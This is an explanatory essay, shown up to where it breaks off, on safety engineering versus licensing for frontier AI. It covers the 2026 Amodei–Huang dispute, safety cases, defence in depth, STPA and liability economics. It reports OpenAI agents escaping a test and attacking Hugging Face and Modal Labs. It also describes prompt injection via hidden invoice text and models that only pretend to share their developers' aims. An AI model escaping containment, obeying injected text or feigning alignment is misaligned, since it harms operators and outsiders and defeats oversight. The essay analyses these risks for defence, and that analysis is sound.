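# Safety Engineering Versus Licensing as Ways to Reduce AI Risk

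## The two approaches and who argues for them

People who worry about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to prevent it. Some rely on safety engineering, in which developers build protections into their systems, test them and hold back whatever fails, while the rest of society strengthens its defences against what gets through. Others want licensing, a rule that nobody may build or release a product until an authority has approved it. The harms they worry about include attacks on computer networks, help with making biological weapons, and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and the few companies, or labs, that train them. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

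Both camps draw on examples from older industries. Cars, aircraft and medicines all became much safer over the twentieth century, and much of the dispute is about what made them safer.

### The dispute of September 2026

Advocates of the two approaches appeared in the same keynote on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's yearly conference in San Francisco. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI labs use to train and run their models.

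Amodei spoke first and compared AI companies to carmakers. He argued that when a rival carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, a company should examine itself before it blames the rival, even if it believes its own record is the best in the industry (金融界, *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律*, a Chinese financial news report, 2026). He described the next step as "Let's recommit to transparency. Let's invest more in safety" (ABC7 San Francisco, *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*, 2026). After that, he wanted the companies to organise and "set standards for everyone" (Kelly, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, 2026). He added that slowing the frontier would not freeze the technology, because companies and society have so far drawn only 5 to 10 per cent of the value in existing AI.

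Huang disagreed about the law. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He saw safety as an engineering problem that companies could manage with proper test environments and enough verification, and 金融界 reports that he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He also argued that market forces already punish bad products, so a company that doubts its product will pause voluntarily (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*).

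Amodei spoke in general terms on stage, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he had published three days earlier, describes the outside checks he wants. It proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and he called on governments to require it of the other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments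 where possible.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand the results. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By November he had turned his proposals into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole.

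By then, politicians and executives had taken sides. 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Huang, President Donald Trump, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson favored leaving safety mainly to the companies. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down. Musk separately proposed that the leading companies test one another's models before release.

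### What Huang accepts

Eight days after Dreamforce, *The New York Times* published a long podcast interview in which Ezra Klein pressed Huang on these points. Huang's position there was much more complicated than the line about new laws.

Dina (2026) reports the exchange in *'Don't ship the product'*. Huang said the escape of OpenAI's agents had revealed two engineering problems. The first was containment, which requires testers to isolate agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no route to outside systems. The other was alignment, by which he meant forbidding a program to use certain methods even when they would achieve its goal. He concluded that if containment is impossible, "we have to shut the labs down". He also backed third-party safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most labs put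 80 per cent into making models more capable. He expected the labs' ratio to reverse.

Klein doubted that companies in a race could police themselves, and cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees made the same point. Huang disagreed, saying that these are "companies with agency" and that nobody forces them to launch what they believe to be unsafe (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026). On regulation, he said, "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it."

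This position fits badly with the slogan from Dreamforce in two ways. First, someone has to decide that a lab cannot contain its experiments, and someone needs the power to close it. A market will do neither in time if the first failure is catastrophic. Second, the advice not to ship a bad product addresses only part of the problem, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any decision about release. Huang's answer to that is containment, which is sound engineering but does not settle who checks the sandbox.

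At the All-In summit, the day before Dreamforce, Huang had already suggested outside assessment modeled on financial audits, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). That comparison implies more legal regulation than he may have intended, because most countries require listed companies to have their accounts audited.

Huang has held the underlying view for years. In a 2023 interview with Goldman Sachs, he argued for developing AI as fast as possible because "safety requires technology", and pointed to how much safer passenger cars had become as their technology advanced. His example from AI was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give more accurate and appropriate ones. The comparison with cars is fair, but it doesn't establish his conclusion by itself. Cars gained seat belts, airbags and better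 brakes in the same decades in which governments wrote safety standards for them, so the fall in deaths alone doesn't show how much was due to the inventions and how much to the rules that put them in every car.

### Who gains from which answer

Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so slower frontier development would probably mean fewer orders. It has other interests at stake too. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* noted in July 2026 that Huang's good relations with the Trump administration had coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents attacked. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company released its own hardware and software safeguards for controlling AI agents two weeks after Dreamforce. Nvidia therefore has a product to sell if safety is an engineering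 problem.

The labs that ask for rules have interests too. Huang told Axios that some companies hope for help from government in "creating regulations to their advantage". Fortune (2025) had earlier quoted him as saying, more bluntly, that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". This is close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, made a related charge about Amodei's second step. Labs that set standards together would need a waiver from competition law, which Amodei has asked the American government to grant. Gomez told *The Times* that the result would be a "cartel by any other name" (quoted in Ingham). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow development.

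Amodei mentions this accusation in his essay. He would presumably reply that Anthropic's proposals also bind Anthropic, and that it has adopted the first of them without waiting for rivals. This is true, but a burden shared by every firm can still favor the one best able to bear it. Gomez also competes with the companies he accuses. Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it, so their arguments need checking against evidence from elsewhere.

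### Three things called engineering or resilience

The two sides disagree partly because "safety engineering" and "resilience" can refer to work on the product, the organisation that runs it, or the society around both.

The basic unit of safety engineering is the engineered safeguard, a technical feature that prevents or limits harm, such as a brake, a filter on a model's outputs or a shutdown control. Some safeguards are fail-safe, meaning that the system goes to a harmless state when a part fails. A train's air brakes, for example, apply when the pipe loses pressure. Since any one safeguard may fail, engineers like to put several in sequence so that one failure does not cause harm, an arrangement called defence in depth. It protects less than it seems to if the safeguards share a flaw, because one weakness can then defeat several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.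 For example, if the same trick can fool two filters, the second adds no protection against that trick.

A well-designed plant can still have tired night staff and a manager who ignores alarms. Resilience engineering is the school of safety science that studies how organisations anticipate, monitor, respond to and learn from trouble. Much of what Huang and Amodei discussed concerns how an organisation behaves rather than the design of a device, such as the share of effort it puts into verification, its willingness to examine its own record and its decision to delay a launch.

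The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case against licensing on societal resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack on its records whether or not the attacker used an AI model, and whether or not the model's maker had a licence.

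Someone who favours one of these may well reject another. For example, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever alters them can strip out the developer's safeguards. A supporter of open release therefore has to trust society's defences more and the product's less. Huang leans this way, and argued in remarks reported by Fortune that anyone who wants safe and responsible development should "do it in the open". A person who fears a harm from which society could not recover will find little comfort in societal resilience, and will want strong safeguards in the model and a check on the lab before release. Some resilience engineers distrust written requirements because they think staff who work to a checklist stop looking for what it omits. Amodei wants safeguards inside the product and outside checks on the organisation, and he also writes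 in the second part of his essay that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

### What governments can do

Of the measures governments commonly use, licensing is the most restrictive and liability the least. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. For example, a driver injured by a faulty brake can sue the carmaker. The state doesn't have to inspect brakes or decide how they should be built. Huang relies heavily on liability, and told Klein that a lab that let a dangerous system loose could face civil and even criminal claims.

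Disclosure rules go further. They require a company to publish how it manages risk and to report serious incidents, but the company may still release what it likes. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, is an example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that his company at first asked only for disclosure because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody could tell which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He argues that detailed rules would have created paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later.

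A standard is a written, testable requirement, and it may be voluntary or binding. A government can make a standard binding without inspecting every product in advance. It can allow self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the standard and the state checks and penalises afterwards. In the United States, for example, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars already on sale and order recalls.

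In a third-party audit, someone other than the maker examines the product or the organisation. The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts is a familiar example, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a more intrusive version. An auditor's report may embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but it does not by itself stop a sale.

Licensing requires an authority's approval before a system can be used. In the United States, for example, a new type of airliner may not carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design. In some industries the applicant must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The authority then judges whether the argument holds. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI models to the US Senate in 2023.

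The order from light to heavy is only rough. Unlimited liability can frighten a company more than a licence that the authority grants to every applicant within a week. Real proposals also combine measures. Amodei's scheme in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is based on the FAA and would apply to models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, would test each such model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that it judged unacceptable, but the scheme does not require every model to wait for approval. The practical difference between this and a licence might be small, depending on how long the tests took and whether the company could release its model in the meantime.

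Huang's objections are narrower than "no new laws" suggests. He told Goldman Sachs in 2023 that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, with the highway safety agency covering cars, the FAA covering aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration covering anything people consume. He rejected a single "universal, galactic, planetary" system for all AI, on the grounds that no regulator could know enough to run it. But the FAA certifies aircraft before they fly, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before anyone sells them. So Huang accepts licensing where AI goes into an airliner or a drug, and opposes it for the general-purpose model underneath. He said much the same two days after Dreamforce, at a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described careful testing before release as "good old-fashioned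 engineering" and asked lawmakers to regulate products and leave the technology alone. He even allowed that legislators could add new laws where needed.

An opponent of licences for frontier models can therefore consistently support liability, disclosure, binding standards and compulsory audits. People still disagree about whether a general-purpose model is more like an aircraft, which somebody should approve as a whole, or more like steel, which goes into many products that each have their own rules.

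### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

No single body of evidence can decide between the two approaches, partly because they make different kinds of claims. Huang's claim that market forces suffice is about incentives. Economic theory can show under what conditions a company has reason to spend enough on safety, and when the threat of a lawsuit is not enough. Whether those conditions hold for AI is a separate question. Engineering theory can likewise explain why defence in depth works and when a common cause can make its layers fail together, but not how often that happens.

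The history of other industries is the natural place to check whether safety came from technology or from rules. Railways, cars, steam boilers, medicines and aircraft offer more than a century of accidents, inventions and laws, and the dates at least allow a comparison of harm before and after each change. But inventions and laws often arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, and technologies such as boilers are not very similar to language models.

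Controlled tests can measure how often a particular safeguard on an AI system fails against a particular attack. They do not measure how the safeguard would perform against an attacker with more time, or what would happen if a company never installed it. Incidents show which failures occur outside the laboratory and what stopped them, but they do not give a reliable failure rate, because companies report only some of them.

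Studies of compliance costs can partly test the complaint that licences protect the largest firms, by comparing what a rule costs small and large developers. These studies don't measure how much harm the rule prevents. AI rules already in force can show whether companies comply and whether regulators use their powers. Most of these rules are too recent to show whether accidents have become rarer.

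## How safety engineering works and why it uses standards

Engineers who build aircraft controls, nuclear plants and railway signals follow much the same process. These are critical systems, meaning their failure could kill people or cause serious damage, and engineers must show that they are safe enough before anyone relies on them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the process in eight steps and ask how much of it works for AI. Both are computer scientists who have written about the safety of critical software since the 1980s.

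Suppose, for example, that a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with the company's orders and sends money from its bank account. Agents that hold payment credentials already exist. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of their security, an attacker can trick them into revealing or misusing those credentials through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads.

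### From the boundary to the safety case

The engineers first decide what the system includes. The model cannot lose money by itself, so the system also includes the software that connects it to the bank, the list of approved suppliers, the clerk who handles queries, and the AI company that can update the model overnight. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often cause failures by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They point out that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane, because the hazards depend on where the software runs.

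Next the engineers list hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. In one established method, HAZOP, they consider what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or absent. For example, a late payment might bring a penalty, and a wrong one might go to a thief. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if the output were a lie.

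Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start by asking what each person affected by an agent values, and turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues the reason. This reveals the appointment even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked. Applying the same method to the payment agent would show that suppliers want their bank details kept private, which a company worried only about theft might miss.

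No system is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, British practice is to reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. The company in the example might accept one small misdirected payment a year. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a year, the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The company might also decide that no single mistake may cost more than £5,000.

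The engineers then design safeguards to meet these targets. They try to remove a hazard before they guard against it. If the agent can pay only the accounts on a list that it cannot edit, an invoice with a thief's account number does little harm. For the hazards that remain, they have several standard designs:

- **Fail-safe design.** If the checking software crashes, payments stay unsent. This works only where doing nothing is harmless. An invoice can usually wait a day, but wages may not, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air.
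- **Interlocks.** An interlock makes an action impossible until some condition holds. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and a bank's software can refuse any payment above £5,000 until a second employee approves it.
- **Redundancy.** Two or more components do the same job. For example, two programs could read each invoice, and the payment would go ahead only if they agreed on the amount.

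Defence in depth combines such safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers in a nuclear plant. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift towards danger, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if conditions cross a safety limit. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The other two reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI, with simple, well-understood software as a "guard" around a model that nobody fully trusts.

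Doshi and colleagues describe such a guard, software that sits outside an agent and intercepts every action. It blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and asks a person to confirm the rest. In the payment example, it could block transfers to unlisted accounts, require a ledger entry after each payment, allow small repeat payments, and ask for confirmation when a supplier's bank details change. Because the rules sit outside the agent, text that misleads the agent cannot switch them off. The researchers keep confirmations to a minimum because people who receive too many stop reading them. They tested their calendar rules on a simplified mathematical model of the agent, and an automated search found leaks of private data only when the rules were absent. This result assumes that the private data was labelled correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the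 guard for a working agent.

A customer's signed authorisation is not a sufficient safeguard, because the buyer may cancel the order before the money moves. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) therefore recommends that the payment software check the authorisation against current conditions at the time of payment. Safeguards also create hazards. A spending limit can block an urgent payment, and a requirement for several signatures adds delay. The engineers therefore return to the list of hazards and repeat the analysis until the results stop changing.

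The next step, verification, checks that the finished system meets its requirements. Testing alone isn't enough for rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again is about even. A test that established a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. If the company ran 10,000 test payments without an error, it would have only even odds that the next 10,000 would also be free of errors. But if inspectors know the design well enough to be 95 per cent confident beforehand that the system contains no faults, the same test supports a prediction about ten times as long. They can gain that confidence in a short program that enforces a spending limit, but not yet in a large neural network, because nobody understands its workings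 in enough detail.

If Huang means verification in this sense, his advice to put 80 per cent of the effort into it leaves out setting the requirements, the step that fails most often in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify. They trace the accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to requirements that engineers implemented correctly but that did not cover the hazards.

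A safety case combines all of this into one argument. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that it misdirects no more than 1 payment in 10,000. Smaller claims support it, such as the claim that the agent cannot edit the supplier list, and evidence supports each of those. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They also describe a common abuse, "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In their view, AI developers risk this when they argue mainly from tests on a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case for its safety.

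After launch, the engineers monitor the system for warning signs as well as accidents, and revise the safety case. If a self-driving car should stay a metre from pedestrians, each time it comes closer is a warning sign, even if it hits nobody. For the payment agent, a sudden rise in blocked payments would be a reason to investigate. If the AI company replaced the model, much of the old evidence would no longer apply.

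### How layers fail together

A simple calculation shows how much a common-cause failure can weaken defence in depth. Suppose three safeguards protect an agent against fraudulent invoices: its training, a filter on incoming email, and a second model that reviews each payment. Each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 in 1,000.

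Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share. They might all be language models that obey instructions hidden in white text on an invoice. Then 5 per cent of attacks exploit the shared weakness and get past every layer. Among the other 95 per cent, each safeguard misses about 1 attack in 19, and all three miss about 1 in 6,900. In total, just over 5 attacks in 100 get through, which is 50 times the earlier figure.

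| Share of each safeguard's misses due to the common weakness | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | 2 in 1,000 |
| 10 per cent | 11 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 50 in 1,000 |
| All | 100 in 1,000 |

A shared weakness behind just 1 per cent of the misses is enough to double the number of successful attacks. A fourth language model with the same weakness would hardly help in the 50 per cent case. A spending limit would help more, because it works the same way whatever the invoice contains. The calculation also assumes that attackers choose their methods without knowing about the weakness, but once they discover it, they can use it every time.

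Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods of making AI models behave as intended. They compared the methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They found that three of the cheapest methods, including training on human ratings, share almost all their weaknesses because they adjust the same kind of model in similar ways. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses require the most money or reduce performance the most, and Dung and Mai doubt that competing labs will adopt them. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is based on reasoning rather than experiments. If they are right, competition will push labs towards layers of protection that fail together.

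Engineers cannot easily measure how much the components' failures overlap either. Bloomfield and Rushby think that several independently built components are usually more reliable than one, but they know of no practical way to prove that the failures are independent. Some situations are hard, and every component may get them wrong.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents involve no broken part. She treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation. Software controls a machine, operators control the software, managers control the operators, and regulators control the managers. Each level gives instructions to the one below and depends on its feedback. An accident can happen when an instruction is wrong, late or missing, or when the feedback is misleading.

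The payment agent could fail after a manager raises the spending limit to clear a backlog before the holidays. The clerk now has 300 confirmations a day and approves them without reading them. Meanwhile, the AI company releases an update that makes the agent slightly less cautious, and nobody tells the clerk. Each decision is reasonable by itself, and testing each component separately would find nothing wrong.

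Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might happen, as summarised in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of an AI safety case and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He also noted that all frontier companies had published safety frameworks, but none described a structured method of hazard analysis in any detail.

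The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. An agent that makes instant, irreversible payments to other companies' agents would have both properties. Delaying each large payment by an hour would loosen the coupling. An extra layer of checks might make things worse if it added complexity. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about safeguards in general.

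Perrow's claim is hard to test because it does not specify how often the accidents will happen. Commercial aircraft are complex and tightly coupled, yet they very rarely crash. Researchers have studied how some groups, called "high-reliability organisations", run dangerous systems with few accidents. Their work is compatible with Perrow's claim if good organisation makes accidents rare but not impossible. Rare accidents would be acceptable in payment systems, but perhaps not in a system whose first accident could be a catastrophe.

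Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering, look for four abilities in an organisation. The company with the payment agent should anticipate trouble, for example by expecting more fraud when staff are on holiday. It should monitor signs of trouble and be able to respond, perhaps by freezing the account within minutes and paying wages by hand. It should also learn from both near misses and losses.

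Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible, although its methods can still provide early warning. The release of a pathogen, for example, cannot be undone in the way that a bank can sometimes reverse a payment.

### What carries over to AI

The payment agent is an easy case because it does only one task. The engineers know where its money can go, and they can use simple software to block payments it shouldn't make. Bloomfield and Rushby think that hazard analysis, guards, defence in depth and safety cases can all be applied to AI systems like this one. The general-purpose models these systems are built on raise three main difficulties.

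**Unclear boundaries.** The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the products that others will build with it. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies alter models and combine them with other software, and that no standard way exists to record who depends on what. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build each application must do much of the hazard analysis. This supports Huang's request that lawmakers regulate products rather than the technology. But Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a general-purpose model may need stronger assurance than any one application, since a fault in the model would affect every application built on it.

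Frontier AI has no accepted failure rates. Labs mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds indicate what a model could do but not how likely the harm is. Some labs also assess how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, but each release may then look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. For existential risks, Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest a failure rate of around one in a trillion. The usual tests of AI models, such as red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), do not provide anywhere near that level of confidence.

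Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering fields and "actually write a damn specification". Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who once worked alongside builders of high-reliability equipment, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He argues that a bridge designer knows what the bridge must do and can state the loads and winds it must withstand, but nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs an innovative company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Byrnes still regards the engineers' practices as the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but he doesn't know how to apply them.

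One reader, citing Leveson, replied to Byrnes that engineers do not need to specify everything a system should do if they specify the outcomes it must avoid. Byrnes had already considered a similar reply. He expects a capable AI to find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and says nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of the list.

Which of them is right depends on the prohibition. Ordinary software can enforce "never pay an unlisted account", because it only has to compare account numbers, but it cannot enforce "never help anyone make a biological weapon", because someone or something has to interpret the request first. If another AI model interprets it, that model may share the weaknesses of the one it is checking. The traditional process is therefore most useful where a simple check can detect the harm, but most of the harms that worry supporters of licensing cannot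 be detected that way.

### Where standards, assessors and regulators come in

Supporters of regulation often reply to people like Huang that safety engineering already contains rules, which is true of aviation and nuclear power. Industries write the process down in standards so that each company does not have to decide for itself how careful to be. For example, engineers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, to grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid an accident. A higher grade requires stricter development and testing. Standards also allow outsiders to check whether a company has followed the process.

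Independent assessors mainly help with verification and judge the safety case. They are needed more when the possible harm is greater, because engineers are poor judges of their own mistakes. Regulators may set the tolerable risk, decide whether to accept the safety case, and require repairs after launch.

Much of this can exist without law. ISO is a private body that cannot force anyone to follow its standards, but a carmaker can require its suppliers to do so by contract. A company can hire an assessor, and a bank could refuse to connect any payment agent that had not passed an outside assessment. But a company can also dismiss an assessor it pays, or skip the assessment if it sees no benefit. Voluntary standards may also be weak. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests of automatic emergency brakes that American carmakers had built to a voluntary standard. The brakes helped somewhat against rear-end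 collisions but not at all against collisions at intersections. The US highway safety agency has since written a stricter, mandatory rule.

Other parts of the process need legal powers. British law requires operators of offshore installations to produce safety cases. In aviation, companies report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can ground a fleet or order every operator to make a repair. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some of the repairs are imperfect. This is an argument for compulsory reporting and repair, whether or not an authority approves the product first, but only if the early failures are survivable.

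Deciding how much risk is tolerable is the hardest decision to leave to a company. A company may risk its own money, but a frontier lab's mistakes could harm people who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive to publish how it decides what risk is tolerable.

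So the reply is a good answer to anyone who treats engineering and rules as alternatives, but a weaker argument for licensing, because binding standards can also work through self-certification. A licensing authority would also need criteria for judging applications. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems. Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules too soon. British safety law generally sets a goal and lets the operator argue how to meet it, which leaves room for new designs but requires a regulator expert enough to recognise a bad argument.

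## What economic theory says about markets, liability and rules

Economists have worked out when Huang's view that markets already punish unsafe products holds. They usually say a firm is spending enough on safety when another dollar of precautions would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Suppose a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and an accident does harm h. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that cares only about profit will choose the same x in some circumstances and far less in others.

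### When customers make a firm careful

If a buyer expects to lose £500 a year through one payment agent's mistakes and nothing through a rival's, the buyer would pay up to £500 a year more for the rival. A maker therefore gains by adding any safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents. More generally, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for risky products, so firms have the right incentives even if nobody can sue them.

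Market pressure leads firms to reduce risk only if customers can see the risk and are the ones who suffer from it. When the victims are people other than its customers, a profit-seeking firm has a reason to protect them only if it must compensate them, and then only for losses up to the amount it can pay.

Many AI failures meet the first two conditions fairly well. Models that invent facts annoy paying customers, and a lab that fixed the problem would win customers from its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore expects competition to produce plenty of work on frequent failures that hurt customers, but too little on rare catastrophes that hurt everyone else. His examples of such catastrophes include a model that escapes during testing, before it is sold, and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after he published the paper, OpenAI disclosed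 the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is liability, which has two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, so its own costs are x + p(x)h and it chooses the x that is best for society. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court sets that level correctly, the firm meets it, because taking care costs less than paying damages. American courts mostly use negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes liability as the default way of governing frontier AI in the United States.

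Negligence law has a gap that matters for AI because, as Shavell points out, courts judge how carefully a firm acted but rarely how much of the activity it undertook or how much research it did. A court can ask whether a lab ran the tests that other labs run, but it would struggle to decide whether the lab should have invented a better test or trained fewer models.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

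Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which became a standard reference, lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than rules when firms understand a danger better than the state does. The state only has to measure the harm afterwards, and the firm decides how to prevent it. A regulator who knows less will require some useless precautions and overlook some useful ones. Labs know much more than any agency about how they train their models, so liability suits most AI harms better. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even people who write sophisticated rules in advance cannot reliably foresee harms that appear only once a system is in use.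 But labs don't always know more. Governments hold secret information about pathogens and foreign hackers, and a regulator who receives incident reports from every lab can notice a pattern that no single lab would. By Amodei's own account, nobody could yet tell in 2023 and 2024 which dangers would appear, so labs had no advantage over the state in predicting them.

Lawsuits deter a firm only if it expects victims to sue and win. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and Trout doubts that courts could trace harm from many interacting agents to one developer. In theory, courts can compensate by raising damages. If only one in four responsible firms pays, that firm should pay four times the harm. This doesn't help when the firm could not pay for the harm even once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes another remedy, in which the court presumes that a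 system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise, but the victim still has to know whom to sue. For AI, the chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit is therefore mostly a reason to favour regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face is an exception, since OpenAI itself identified the culprit.

Liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation in most industries. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains that a court examines a firm's conduct only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not they cause any. Lawsuits are expensive, and by the estimates Shavell cites, they consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Even so, with many thousands of companies building ordinary products on AI models, suing the few that do damage would be cheaper than inspecting them all. But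 only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a team of inspectors at each would cost very little compared with a disaster costing tens of billions.

### The firm that cannot pay

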